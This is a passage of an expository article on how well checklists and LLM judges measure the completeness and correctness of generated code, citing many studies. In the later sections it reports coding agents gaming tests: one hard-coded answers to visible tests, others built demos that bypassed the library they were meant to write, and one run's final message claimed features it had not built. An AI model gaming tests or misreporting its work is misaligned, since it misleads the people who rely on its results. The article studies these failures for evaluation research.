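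van der Kuil and colleagues split items that confused partial with complete reporting. For example, one item asked whether a paper gives the size of each group for all the models it tested, and LLMs tended to say yes if it did so for some of them. The new list has one item for the final model and another for all models. Other items got examples of what counts. Agreement among the five models and the human expert, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders), rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the PTSD papers. It was about the same on papers about two other topics.

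Better wording probably explains only part of this improvement. The researchers also removed four items, including the worst one, and removing hard items raises average agreement even if the rest stay the same. The experts didn't grade the PTSD papers again, so the researchers matched the experts' old verdicts to the new items. Four of the five models' rankings of the PTSD papers moved closer to the experts' ranking. GPT-5 mini's correlation with the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41, even though it agreed with them more often on single items.

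### Checklists against overall scores

Most studies that compare yes-or-no items with an overall score use text, not code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, had 12 models grade summaries and chatbot replies. An earlier method, G-Eval, asks for a rating, usually from 1 to 5, on qualities such as fluency. CheckEval replaces each rating with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly, and the score is the share of yes answers. This raised agreement between the models by 0.45 on average.

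The checklist improved the judges' agreement with people much less than their agreement with one another. Averaged over the 12 models, the correlation with human scores for the summaries rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The gain was largest for some of the models that had done badly with ratings. Mistral-Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On the chatbot replies, two of the 12 models did worse with the checklist.

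*OpenBioRQ* reports a similar gain in agreement between judges. The correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist replaced free scoring on a few broad qualities. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared these scores with those of human experts.

In *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a separate checklist for each instruction. The researchers also used checklists to choose the best of several answers, and they report that this raised the score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, by 6.3 percentage points.

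Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, are less enthusiastic about checklists. They tested six ways of writing them with eight judge models. When the judge chose between two answers, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. When the judge rated a single answer from 1 to 5, the choice of checklist mattered more than whether there was one. For every model, both the best and the worst results came from using a checklist.

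This conflicts with the more favourable results for CheckEval, but the two studies used checklists differently. Lee and colleagues calculate the score from the yes answers. Furuhashi and colleagues have the judge answer the items and then give a separate rating, which doesn't have to follow from those answers. The human ratings in their scoring test were also rather inconsistent, with correlations of only 0.35 on the easy questions and 0.52 on the hard ones, which limits how closely any judge could agree with them.

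Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time from the checklists that had lowered agreement with people. About 40% of the items lowered agreement, though usually not by much. But when the researchers read a sample of these harmful items, more than 85% seemed usable. They suspect the problem lay partly in the human ratings. No way of writing items was best for every model, but GPT-4o did best in both tests with items that name the expected content, such as whether the answer gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres.

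Yes-or-no answers may not suit every question. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLMs and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5, and it cites earlier work in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on yes-or-no ones. However, its scales are for scoring whole outputs, not single checklist items. A scale would keep information that a yes-or-no verdict loses when an item is a matter of degree, such as whether help text is easy to follow, but it would add nothing for an item like "reads a CSV file".

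### Separate items that the judge scores as one

Items can overlap in practice even if their wording doesn't. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which an LLM judge compares two answers. They had four judges score the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also give an overall verdict. The correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, so five scores gave little more information than one. Good answers are often both correct and complete, which explains some correlation, but probably not this much.

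The overall verdicts didn't follow from the five scores either. The scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. Both are fairly weak judges by current standards. A completeness score avoids this second problem because a formula calculates it from the verdicts on individual items, but the formula can't separate items that the judge failed to distinguish.

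On the splitter's checklist, "readable", "well organised" and "easy to maintain" would probably act as one item with three times the weight. The writer can check for this overlap by grading a batch of different programs. If two items nearly always get the same verdict, one of them may be unnecessary.

### Where people disagree

Some items have no single right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human ratings that earlier researchers had used to test LLM judges. In one set, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4 on how well they described the change and how well they explained the reason for it. Their ratings were at least two points apart on 45% of the messages for the description and 50% for the reason. In another set, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of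 Java code. Their agreement was just 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

Researchers usually combine such ratings into one "correct" label, often the median. This can make a judge look better than it is, because a median is steadier than any one person's ratings and therefore easier to agree with. On the messages whose explanations divided people most, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When He, Shan and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's.

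Newer judges were not consistently better. On readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.40 for one student against the rest. Two methods that combine several judgements from a smaller model did better, at 0.46 and 0.52, but did worse than people on most of the other ratings. Using a stronger judge therefore won't make "the code is readable" an objective item.

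### Easy to check or worth checking

A writer who wants every item to be objective may fill the checklist with things that are easy to check. In OCTOBENCH, 79.2% of the items check formats, style and policies, 12.5% check whether the agent wrote the required code, and 2.2% concern tests. That mix is reasonable for a benchmark about following rules, though Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may under-represent qualities such as clear explanation. But a 20-item checklist for the splitter with the same mix would have about 16 items on formats, style and policies and only two or three on the program's features.

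*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, provides some evidence that checklists and people's preferences measure different things. Human evaluators scored answers on a rubric, filled in a checklist, and ranked the answers by preference. They agreed with one another more on the checklist (a correlation of 0.52) than on the rubric scores (0.29). But their preferences matched the rubric scores better than they matched the checklist. The checklist may have missed something the evaluators valued, or an appealing style may have swayed their preferences and rubric scores, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

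Revising a checklist to improve agreement carries the same risk. Van der Kuil and colleagues removed four items, two of which covered whether a paper explains why data are missing and which variables are related to the gaps. Those details may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the paper, even if graders can't agree on whether the paper provides them.

Deciding what matters before wording the items helps avoid this. An item about what a program does can be both objective and important. "Ben owes Ana 30 euros" is easier to check than "computes each person's share" and closer to what the friends want to know. For code quality, it is harder to make an item objective without losing some of what matters, as with the item about the function that doesn't print.

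Soft items can stay on the list if people grade them and the results are reported separately from the main score. Similarly, van der Kuil and colleagues suggest that LLMs grade the well-specified items while people concentrate on the ambiguous ones. When they ranked papers using only the items with high agreement, the correlation with the experts' ranking was between 0.58 and 0.93, while the low-agreement items gave rankings that were sometimes no better than chance. Some of that difference is expected because they sorted the items by agreement. For the splitter, the report could show a score based on the firm items alongside two programmers' opinions of how well organised the code is.

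## Completeness and correctness as separate properties

A program's answers can be right or wrong whether or not it contains everything on the checklist. The standards bodies ISO and IEC therefore treat completeness and correctness as separate qualities. Their joint information technology standard 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines *functional completeness* as a product's capability to offer functions for "all the specified tasks and intended users' objectives", and *functional correctness* as its capability to "provide accurate results when used by intended users".

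The draft of a companion standard, from ISO/IEC (2026), measures both with the same formula:

*X* = 1 − *A*/*B*

For completeness, *B* is the number of functions in the specification and *A* is the number missing from the product. For correctness, *B* is the number of functions the evaluator considers and *A* is the number that don't give acceptable results. A function counts as missing if the product cannot perform it, so an empty placeholder is missing even if it has the right name.

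To state the two definitions more formally, let *R* be the set of requirements and *D* the set of inputs the specification covers. For an input *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the result of program *P* and *S*(*x*) the set of results the specification allows.

- *P* is complete if, for every requirement *r* in *R*, *P* has a part that performs *r*.
- *P* is correct if, for every input *x* in *D*, *P*(*x*) is in *S*(*x*).

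Both definitions begin with "for every", but they range over sets of very different sizes. The splitter's *R* has ten members, and a reviewer can go through them in a few minutes. Its *D* contains every expense file the friends could write, and the program is incorrect if it gives a wrong result for even one of them.

The definitions also overlap. If the specification requires JSON output and the program has none, it gives the wrong result when someone requests JSON, so it is incorrect as well as incomplete. A fully correct program is therefore complete for every requirement that affects its results, but it may still lack required tests. People often use "correct" more narrowly, to mean that the functions a program does have work properly. The ISO/IEC measure allows this narrower meaning, since it lets the evaluator consider only the functions that are present.

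### Four versions of the splitter

The table applies these measures to four versions of the splitter. Nine of the ten checklist items are functions of the program. The tenth, the tests, accompanies the program, so the last two columns leave it out.

| Version | Items that appear in the code | Functions it can perform | Functions present that give right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has all ten items, but divides by the number of payers | 10/10 | 9/9 | 7/9 at most |
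| Lacks JSON output, history and help text, but is otherwise right | 7/10 | 6/9 | 6/6 |
| Has all ten items, but does not start | 10/10 | 0/9 | None to check |
| Has all ten items, but the function for saving history is empty | 10/10 | 8/9 | 8/8 |

In the first version, the shares are wrong and so are the payments it prints. The third might fail to start because its first line loads a package that does not exist. None of the ten items is about that line, so a judge that reads the code item by item could easily overlook it. The fourth contains this:

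```python
def save_history(results):
    pass
```

In Python, a function whose body is only `pass` does nothing. A judge that reads the body will see this, but one that only searches for the function's name may mark the checklist item as met.

If a judge gives credit for whatever appears in the code, the version with three missing features gets the lowest score of the four, even though the friends could use it to settle up. Two of the versions with full marks would be useless to them because one prints the wrong debts and the other prints nothing. The ISO/IEC rule on missing functions lowers the scores of the third and fourth versions, but to apply it, the judge has to find out what the program can actually do. The rule doesn't lower the score of the version with the faulty division, because that version does compute a share.

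### From a high score to correct code

Someone who trusts the splitter because it scored 0.95 is relying on an inference with five premises:

1. The checklist covers every requirement.
2. If a program meets an item, it behaves correctly in that respect.
3. The judge's verdicts are accurate.
4. Parts that work alone also work together.
5. The average does not hide a fatal fault.

With a score of 1.00, the average can't obscure a failed item because there are none, so the program would be correct if the other four premises were true. A lower score could show at most that the program has no serious faults. If any premise is false, correctness is no longer guaranteed, but a high score may still make it more likely that the program works.

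### Coverage of the requirements

For a small program with a written specification, full coverage is a realistic aim, since the checklist writer can go through the specification sentence by sentence. In a larger project, an agent can also pick up requirements the client took for granted. Gerek and colleagues' agent bases its checklist items partly on the contracts in the existing code, which define what each function should accept and return.

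But the ISO/IEC definition of completeness includes users' objectives, which may be unwritten. The ISO/IEC draft says it is very difficult to specify all stated and implied needs at the start of development, and advises evaluators to measure again as the requirements change. The splitter's checklist has no item for refunds. It also lists only things the program should do, so a splitter that overwrote the friends' expense file with its own results could meet all ten items.

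More rigorous methods have this problem too. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that even a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification may be wrong, or it may assume something that fails in practice, for example that no other program is writing to the same file. If Ana and Ben run the splitter at the same time with a shared history file, one run could erase the other's entry, even though the program saves history correctly when one person uses it.

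### From presence to behaviour

An item can describe behaviour directly, as in "for Ana's dinner, the program prints that Ben owes Ana 30 euros". A program that meets this item behaves correctly for that dinner, but it might fail on every other file. In the extreme case, the answer for Ana's dinner could be hard-coded.

The writer could widen the item to "for every valid file, the program divides each bill by the number of people who took part". Meeting that item entails correct division, but the judge now has to establish that it holds for every valid file. Items that entail a lot about behaviour are harder to judge than items about the presence of code, which entail little.

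An experiment from September 2026 shows how little an item's presence can imply about correctness. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote Rust programs for Zstandard (Zstd), a data compression format, and hidden tests checked them. Some prompts told the agent to use a particular testing method or verification tool, while the default prompt did not. Each prompt had 160 runs.

Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a *jump table* that lets a program find each one. One prompt told the agent to use Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code matches its specification. The agent wrote a test for the jump table in 89 of the 160 runs with that prompt, and in 89 runs with the default prompt. Both groups would therefore have scored the same on a checklist item such as "has a test for the jump table".

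The tests in the Verus runs were worse, however. They more often had wrong expected results or used four identical streams, which let a program pass even if it mixed the streams up. The programs from these runs also did much worse on the jump table in the hidden tests. The link to Verus may be a coincidence, since there is no obvious reason why it would lead to bad ordinary tests. Either way, a checklist item that only covers whether a test exists would not have shown the difference.

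Another common bug was in the order of bits, which a Zstd program has to reverse between writing and reading. Some of the agent's tests used palindromes, such as 1001, so they passed whether or not the program reversed the bits. A test with 1000 would have exposed the bug. In one run, the agent identified bit order as a risk, worked out the expected behaviour separately and audited the code, but the code it delivered still had the bug, along with a palindromic test that passed.

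Some of the proofs had even less substance. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers were above zero and no greater than a certain limit, then proved exactly that. The proof is valid, but it would still be valid if the rest of the program were wrong.

Other proofs were about the right calculation but did not catch the mistake in it. One step of the format requires this value:

`byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`

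Here `<< 8` multiplies by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. In many runs the agent replaced the last `+` with `|`, which combines binary digits without carrying. The two versions give the same result if the second byte is 0. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the faulty version gives 32,512. When prompted to use SMT solvers, which check logical formulas automatically, the agent proved properties related to this calculation but often still wrote the wrong version.

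The splitter's own tests have much the same weakness, because everyone in the test file paid for something, so the tests never cover a person who paid for nothing. In all these cases, a checklist could have required more than the presence of a test. A judge can check "has a jump-table test with four different streams" as easily as "has a jump-table test", but the person writing the checklist has to anticipate the mistake.

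### What a judge can learn by reading

Reading code has one advantage over testing. A test of Ana's dinner shows only that the splitter gets that dinner wrong, but a reader who understands the line with `len(payers)` knows that the splitter is wrong for every file in which the number of payers differs from the number of people sharing a bill.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) argues that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take internal structure into account. Its example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore check only a negligible sample, and whole classes of critical cases may go untested. The well-known remark that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but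 never to show ..." is a corollary of this argument.

By reading code, a judge can in principle establish something about all inputs, which a sample of tests usually cannot. But Dijkstra had proofs in mind. To show that a simple loop finds the first suitable value in a sequence, he works through a long argument by mathematical induction, and admits that its pomp and length infuriate him. A judge that marks an item as met and cites a line has not given such an argument. If it finds no bug, there may still be one, just as there may be after a passed test.

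Tests are still useful despite the remark. A single run on Ana's dinner proves that the splitter has a fault, however many judges have passed the code. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* also explains that there are exceptions to the rule in its title. If a function has only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. If a tester can prove that the code handles all the inputs in a class the same way, one test from each class is enough. The second method combines reading with running, because the tester has to understand the code to identify the classes.

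Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits every method of checking programs. It concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on its source text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Computes the right shares for every valid file" is a semantic property. A text search can check whether a program "contains a function called `save_history`" because that depends on the source text.

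The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. No algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose there were a perfect checker for programs that square numbers. To find out whether a program *A* finishes on a certain input, one could write a new program that first runs *A* on that input and then squares a number. The new program squares numbers only if *A* finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no such checker can exist. The same argument works for other semantic properties.

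An LLM judge is an algorithm too, so no judge can be right about the behaviour of every possible program, even if it can run the code. But the theorem doesn't imply that a judge must be wrong about the splitter, or about most programs that people write. It gives no error rate, so a judge could err on one ordinary program in a million or on one in three. A checker can avoid the limit by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs that come with a proof it can verify. If a judge passes the faulty division, it has misread the code, and a better judge could avoid that mistake.

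Some behaviour is also hard to judge from source code because it depends on what happens while the application is running. The judge in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which scores web applications from their code and screenshots, had difficulty with form validation, page navigation and features that depend on a user's earlier actions. Each judge's accuracy therefore needs measuring, since rates of false passes differed widely even within Moon and colleagues' test.

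### Parts that work alone

In a small, well-designed program, one part can interfere with another in few ways. The splitter's help text can't affect how it divides a bill. Programmers keep parts separate to limit this interference, and if they succeed, it is reasonable to check each part individually.

Other features do interact. Suppose a version of the splitter handles euros and yen correctly, and saves each trip's debts and adds them to the next trip's. If the history file records the amounts without the currencies, the splitter reads a debt of 100 yen as 100 euros. Each feature works when tested alone. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 50 features form 1,225, so a checklist with one item per feature leaves most possible interactions unchecked.

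*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such combinations fail. Coding agents wrote 30 kinds of program, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and could run tests of individual features as they worked. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and for each task a reference program passes both sets of tests.

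The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points in tasks with more than 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

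Failed combinations don't explain the whole gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests, so its parts didn't work alone either. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best had one. Even an accurate checklist would probably miss failed combinations, as the visible tests do, because it also checks features one at a time. PaperBench has separate items for execution and results partly because correct pieces of code may never produce the final result.

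### Averages and fatal faults

An average is helpful because most faults don't make a program useless. A splitter without help text is still worth having, so a score of zero would be harsh. Weights can make important items count for more, as they did for item 4 earlier.

Even so, a very high average leaves plenty of room for faults. Suppose a program has 50 features, and each is right with an independent probability of 0.98. On average 49 of them are right, so a perfectly accurate judge would give such programs an average score of 0.98. The probability that all 50 are right is much lower:

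0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Nearly two-thirds of these programs would have at least one faulty feature. Dijkstra gives the general formula, *P* = *p*ᴺ for *N* components, and concludes that *p* must be very close to 1 if the program is large. For a 95% chance that all 50 features are right, each would need a probability of about 0.999 of being right.

The 36% figure assumes that faults in different features are independent. In real programs, one misunderstanding often causes several faults, which makes a program more likely to be either entirely right or wrong in many places. If the 50 features were always all right or all wrong together, the chance of a faultless program would be 98%. The true figure for a given kind of program could be anywhere between 36% and 98%, or below 36% if faults tend to occur one at a time. The calculation also leaves out faults that appear only when features are combined,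 which would lower the chance further.

An average also counts a fault that ruins the program the same as any other failed item. If someone added "the program starts" to the splitter's checklist, the version that doesn't start would fail that item but could still score 10/11, or 0.91. Its completeness under the ISO/IEC measure is 0, because it can't perform any of its functions. A simple remedy is to score only programs that start. This works for fatal faults that the checklist's writer can foresee, but the judge still has to detect them.

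### High test scores without the library

Passing tests doesn't guarantee completeness either. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had coding agents rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to write a reusable library for Angular, a different framework. A library is code for other programs to use and displays nothing by itself, so the 222 hidden tests operated a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

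GitHub's Copilot agent completed 18 runs, half using Claude Opus 4.7 and half using GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but couldn't read the test code. In half of these 12, the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

Besides counting passed tests, the researchers audited the code to see whether the demo called the library for each of four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In some cases the library contained the code, but the demo had its own copy and never used the library's. In others the library had no such code.

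| Model and access to tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no access | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, no access | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, with access | 222 in every run | 2 of 6 |
| GPT, with access | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 of 6 |

The GPT run that passed only 161 tests is an exception. The agent built a real library but never ran the tests available to it. Another GPT run passed 221 tests without building a library. It produced only a demo in a single file of 1,758 lines, but its final message described a finished set of table components with sorting, selection and resizing.

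The researchers confirmed the audit by *ablation*: they replaced a library function with one that does nothing, then reran its tests to see what depended on it. In one GPT run and one Claude run, the original code had passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing. With the library's resizing code disabled, the GPT version still passed all 29, while the Claude version failed 12. Ablation had no effect in any of the 12 cases where the audit had found unused library code.

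The demos behaved almost exactly like the original, but anyone who tried to use the table in another application would have found parts of it missing. These results come from one task and two versions of one agent, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere. The results also show how a completeness item can be too weak. A judge would mark "The library has code for sorting" as met even if nothing used that code. "The demo sorts its rows by calling the library" would fail in those cases, and a judge can check it by following the calls in the source code.

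### Finding omissions

Checking completeness is most useful for finding what is missing. If the splitter has no code that produces JSON, JSON output won't work, and you can tell without running it. If the code is there, it may still be wrong, unused or empty. A justified "not met" is therefore stronger evidence than a justified "met", although a judge that reports something missing may have failed to open the right file.

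An agent's own tests are poor at finding omissions, because an agent that missed a feature is unlikely to write a test for it. In Ma and colleagues' six runs without access to the hidden tests, all the agents wrote their own tests, yet their libraries failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 hidden tests. A checklist based on the specification does not depend on which features the agent noticed.

It can also help before the program is ready to run. The ISO/IEC draft recommends using static measures during development to find problems early, preferably measures with a strong relationship to the behaviour they are meant to predict. For the splitter that lacks JSON output, history and help text, the friends can use the three failed items to decide what to ask the agent to add.

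## How often judges pass code that does not work

The accuracy of the judge's verdicts is the easiest to check of the five premises behind a high score. Researchers collect programs, run them to see which work, and ask the judge whether each one works. The false-pass rate is the share of faulty programs that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of working programs that it fails. Both rates are needed to assess a judge, because one that passes every program has a false-fail rate of zero. In most studies, the judge gives one verdict on a whole function, so the rates are only a rough guide to its accuracy on checklist items.

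### Older judges

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, eight models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. Each judge saw a description of the task, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, but no tests or reference solution. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, passed 50% of the faulty Java methods and failed 28% of the working ones. On Python, it passed 35% of the faulty functions and failed 54% of the working ones. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, passed about 80% of both the working and the faulty Java methods.

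The researchers then read a sample of the judges' mistakes. In 37% of the false passes, the judge had missed a bug. Another 32% depended on code elsewhere in the project that the judge couldn't see. In 27%, the task description was ambiguous, so the verdict wasn't clearly wrong. The most common cause of false fails (33%) was that the judge objected to statements that weren't in the code or said features were missing when they were there.

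Judges can be far more lenient on other tasks. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, given the assignment and the student's code. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

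A majority vote of the 14 judges did not help, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. These rates may not apply to checklist verdicts, because they are for advice about code and the labels come from human judgment rather than from running code.

The splitter's fault is hard to notice because the program works on many files. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 173 faults of this kind, each in a model-written solution to a programming-contest problem. Half of the solutions passed at least 71% of the official tests. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the problem and the code and decided whether the code was correct. On average, they judged 28.6% of the faulty solutions correct. GPT-5.2-Codex did best, with 15.0%, and Gemini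 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 60.1%. The published figures cover only faulty solutions, so a judge that rejected all code would get a perfect score.

Some of the judges also gave the right verdict without finding the fault. Bansal and colleagues asked the judges for a test that would expose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 80% of the solutions as faulty but wrote a valid exposing test for only 48%. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 83% as faulty and wrote a valid test for 75%.

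Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, tested four judges from an IBM production system that checks generated code in COBOL, an old business language. Each judge read 100 programs that a model had deliberately written with several subtle errors. The judges found 45 to 63% of the errors. The share of programs wrongly passed may be different, because a judge that misses some errors in a program can still fail it for others. But if each error had its own checklist item, every missed error would be a false pass on that item. The researchers didn't know how many errors the programs contained, so they used the number found by the judge or a rule-based checker as the total. This leaves out errors that both missed, which makes the judges look better than they were.

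Many of the missed errors were omissions, such as a file operation with no check that it had succeeded. When the researchers added the checker's findings to the prompt, the best judge found 74% of the errors. But it then reported only about two-thirds of the problems it had found without help, so the hints seem to have made it miss other problems.

Judges can also score code too low. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite working programs according to 45 rules, such as "introduce off-by-one errors". This produced 1,962 programs with known scores from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means the program works. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored them from the task description and the code, using three grading methods. Among programs not deliberately paired with the wrong task, the true average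 was 2.94, and the judges' averages were 20 to 53% lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them more likely to report defects. The paper doesn't report false-pass or false-fail rates, and the scale also covers code quality, so the judges may have marked some programs down for style.

### Judges from late 2026

Newer judges make far fewer false passes, at least on short functions. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models checked Python and Java programs against written requirements; 612 of the programs were buggy and 424 were labelled correct. When the models gave only a verdict, they passed 1.0% of the buggy programs and failed 10.6% of those labelled correct.

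Many of those false fails were correct verdicts. The programs labelled correct had passed the strongest public tests available, but Farrag searched for inputs that would break them and found faults in 79 of the 424. In 29 of 39 cases confirmed in one round of checking, a judge had already named the fault. With corrected labels, the false-fail rate drops to 3.7%, or 5.0% if programs that go wrong only at a numeric limit still count as correct. The true rate may be a little higher, because Farrag searched mainly among the programs that judges had rejected.

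The study also repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, so its results can be compared with those of older judges. Their five models failed an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct and passed 11.5% of those labelled buggy. On the same programs, with the same scoring and the original faulty labels, Farrag's judges failed 14.9% and passed 6.8%. Some settings changed along with the models, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

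Individual judges still vary a lot in how often they fail correct code. Measured against the labels before correction, GPT-6 Luna failed 24.8% of the correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash only 1.9%. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a study of hardware designs that found a similar pattern among 12 current models. They failed between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but all except one passed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. OpenAI's Codex agent, which was allowed to run code, passed none of Farrag's 157 buggy programs from one benchmark but failed 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

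The 1% false-pass rate may not hold for larger programs. Farrag's programs are short and self-contained, and many come from benchmarks that have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen correct versions in training. A judge reading a change to a large project has neither advantage.

### Why the errors point in different directions

The rates differ partly because the kinds of fault differ. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the researchers took working functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly passed and used a tool to insert a small bug into each. GPT-4-turbo caught at least 88% of these bugs, although it had passed half of the faulty Java methods in the main test. The functions may have been easier than average, since GPT-4-turbo had already judged them correctly. But an inserted bug often makes a sensible line look odd, while a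 model's own mistake can be a tidy solution to a slightly different problem, as the splitter's division is. Farrag's buggy programs contained planted defects, whereas Bansal and colleagues chose model-written faults for their subtlety. This difference may explain more of the gap between 1.0% and 28.6% than the newer models do.

Judges respond to changes that aren't faults, as well as to the misleading comments and author cues described earlier. When the researchers rewrote working functions without changing what they did, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. It also rejected 47% of the working Java methods that people had written, compared with 28% of all working Java methods, so a sample with more human-written code would have made it look harsher.

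The prompt also affects how often judges are wrong. When Farrag asked the judges to explain their verdict and propose a fix, false fails rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% with corrected labels. False passes hardly changed. A judge that has to suggest a fix may be more likely to find a fault. The effect was smaller in stronger models. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while Claude Haiku 5.5 failed 18.6%.

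Finally, the tests can be wrong. A correct judge then appears too harsh when weak tests accept a faulty program, or too lenient when overly strict tests reject a valid one. In the version of one benchmark that Jin and Chen released, the checking code defined its tests but never ran them, and 252 buggy programs passed.

### The Faros experiment

None of these studies grades code changes with a checklist. The closest match is an experiment by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Its system compares coding models on a customer's past work. One model explores the project and writes a weighted checklist, and another model, the judge, uses it to score each patch from 0 to 1. The judge doesn't run the code and isn't told which model wrote it. Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports how this judge scored patches that had failed their tests.

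This is a vendor's study of its own product. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the judge's faults, but it does have a reason to favor its conclusion that calibration can correct them.

Seven models attempted 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that also draws its tasks and tests from real projects. The judge gave their failed patches average scores from 0.68 (Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1) to 0.87 (Gemini Flash 3). GPT-5's failed patches averaged 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.85. A patch with a score of 0.85 from this judge could therefore easily fail its tests.

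Some failed patches are nearly right and deserve partial credit, so Faros AI also looked separately at patches that passed none of their tests. The highest average judge score in this group was 0.86, for a model that solved 16% of all the tasks, while a model that solved 33% scored lower. Faros AI calls this the "effort halo" because the judge seems to give higher scores to failed code that is structured like the work of a careful engineer.

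Its cause is less clear. Comments don't seem to explain it, since adding or removing them changed the average score by less than 0.01, even when the added comments claimed that the patch was correct. Adding logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches lowered scores by 0.05. Faros AI concludes that the judge responds to overall coding style, but acknowledges that it reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

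The same model's failed patches also scored differently depending on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches averaged 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent. Faros AI treats this as strong evidence that style affects scores, because the model is the same. But a harness can also change how close a model gets to a solution, so some of the difference may be deserved.

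The scores still have some value for comparing models. When Faros AI ranked models by how well their failed patches scored, the order closely matched their real ability (rank correlation 0.94). Faros AI now treats score differences of less than 0.07 as ties. That threshold corresponds to about ten percentage points in success rate, which is a large margin when choosing between leading models. Among four current systems that solved 58 to 68% of their tasks, one with a 60% success rate had the highest average score on completely failed patches, and one with 66% had the lowest.

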